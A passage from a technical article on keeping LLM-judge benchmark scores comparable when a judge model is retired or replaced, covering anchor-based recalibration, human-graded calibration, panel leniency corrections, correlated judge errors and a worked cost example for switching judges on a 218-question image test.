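Zhang and Yang found that recalibration did little to improve individual scores. They used 40 anchors to predict a new version's scores from the old ones. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion reduced the average error from 0.83 points to 0.81, while adding a constant increased it to 0.87. For Gemma, whose new version ranked items in a different order, every conversion they tried increased the error. Recalibration worked better for the GPT pair's pass-or-fail decisions, reducing disagreement from 33% of proposals to 19%.

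The choice of anchors was part of the problem. Clearly good and clearly flawed answers can test whether a judge tells them apart, but they don't represent ordinary answers. When Zhang and Yang used 40 randomly chosen proposals instead, the conversion typically removed about three-quarters of Qwen's average shift. A developer may therefore need two sets of anchors, one for testing a new judge and another for recalibrating it.

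Human grades provide a scale that remains available after a judge is shut down. Sunkavalli calibrated each judge by finding the average difference between its scores and human grades on a few essays, then subtracting that difference from its other scores. Across the judges, the typical error fell from 191 marks to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction based on 100 essays reduced it to 154. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 essays. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which no general correction can remove.

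The correction worked better for averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 fewer marks than Sonnet 4.5 did, which could be mistaken for a sudden decline in students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed the drop on average, and 95% of individual calibrations came within 13 marks of removing it.

Decisions about individual students remained poor. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by people but failed by Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration reduced that share to 10%, but another 16% of all essays were failed by people and passed by the judge, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

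### What a panel adds, and what happens when a judge retires

A panel lets a developer correct for each judge's leniency. To calculate the corrections for GIM's five judges, Patel and colleagues model the score that judge $k$ gives model $i$ on question $j$ as

$$y_{ijk} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y$ is the score converted to log-odds, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The judge's leniency, $\gamma_k$, ranges from +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the five values add up to zero.

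The correction reduces the average underestimate of models' ability from 0.35 to 0.05 when Haiku is the only judge. But the formula uses a single leniency value for each judge across all questions, and the judges agreed less on subjective questions than on calculations, so the correction is probably less reliable for a test that consists mostly of image descriptions.

Patel and colleagues don't discuss retiring a judge, but their formula predicts the effect. If Haiku were retired and the developer took a plain average of the other four judges, the panel would become more lenient, because those four judges' leniency values average +0.135 instead of zero. A score of 50% would rise to about 53%. Subtracting each remaining judge's published correction would keep scores on the original scale.

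A judge that replaces Haiku needs its own correction, but the developer can calculate it without access to Haiku because the other four judges link the old scores to the new ones. With a single closed judge, that link would depend on stored scores alone. The developer can also keep using Gemma 4 31B, the panel's open-weight judge, after providers retire the four closed judges.

A panel can also reveal an unannounced change in a judge. If one judge's scores for the anchors move while the other four judges' scores stay the same, that judge has probably changed.

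Adding more judges does much less for accuracy, because judges share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

On about 5% of the items, all nine judges were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about 1.95 independent ones, so the last four add very little.

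### A 218-question image test whose judge is about to shut down

Suppose a team runs a 218-question image test with a text-only closed judge, A, which will shut down in 90 days. The team has stored 2,616 answers from 12 models and is considering two replacements, B and C. Assume each call costs $0.008, as in the earlier cost estimates.

The team first chooses 48 stored answers as anchors: 12 clearly right, 12 clearly wrong and 24 ordinary ones. People grade them, which should take each grader about an hour. All three judges then grade every anchor three times with the same prompt, which takes $48 \times 3 \times 3 = 432$ calls. Suppose C gives full marks to 30 of the 48 anchors, including several wrong ones. The team then withholds C and continues with B.

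Next, A and B each grade all 2,616 answers twice, which takes 10,464 calls. The second run shows how much each judge's scores vary between runs. Including the anchors, changing the judge takes 10,896 calls and costs about $87. At that price the team has little reason to rely on the 48 anchors alone, although the anchors were useful for rejecting C.

Suppose B's totals are 3.1 points higher on average, but the difference varies between models. Two of the 12 change places:

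| Model | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B minus 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 61.4 | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| Q | 60.6 | 64.9 | 61.8 |

The team should publish B's scores for all 12 models in one table and keep A's scores in an archive. It doesn't need to convert any scores, because B has graded every answer. It also shouldn't claim that either P or Q is better, since the judges disagree and both gaps are small for a test with 218 questions.

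A rival model for which the team has only a published score from A is harder to include. If that score is 60.0, the best estimate of B's score is 63.1. If the 12 differences between the judges have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a 95% range for the rival is

$$63.1 \pm 2.2 \times 1.2 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 63.1 \pm 2.7$$

The range applies only if the rival's answers resemble those of the other 12 models. B may treat much longer answers differently, for example. The team should label the score as converted, or obtain the rival's answers and have B grade them for less than $2.

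After the switch, B regrades one model's 218 stored answers every month, which takes 2,616 calls a year and costs about $21. To keep the risk of a false alarm near 5% for the whole year, the team uses a significance threshold of 0.4% for each check. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, each check has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.8 points. Regrading a second model's answers too would lower the shift detectable at that rate to 2.7 points and double the cost.
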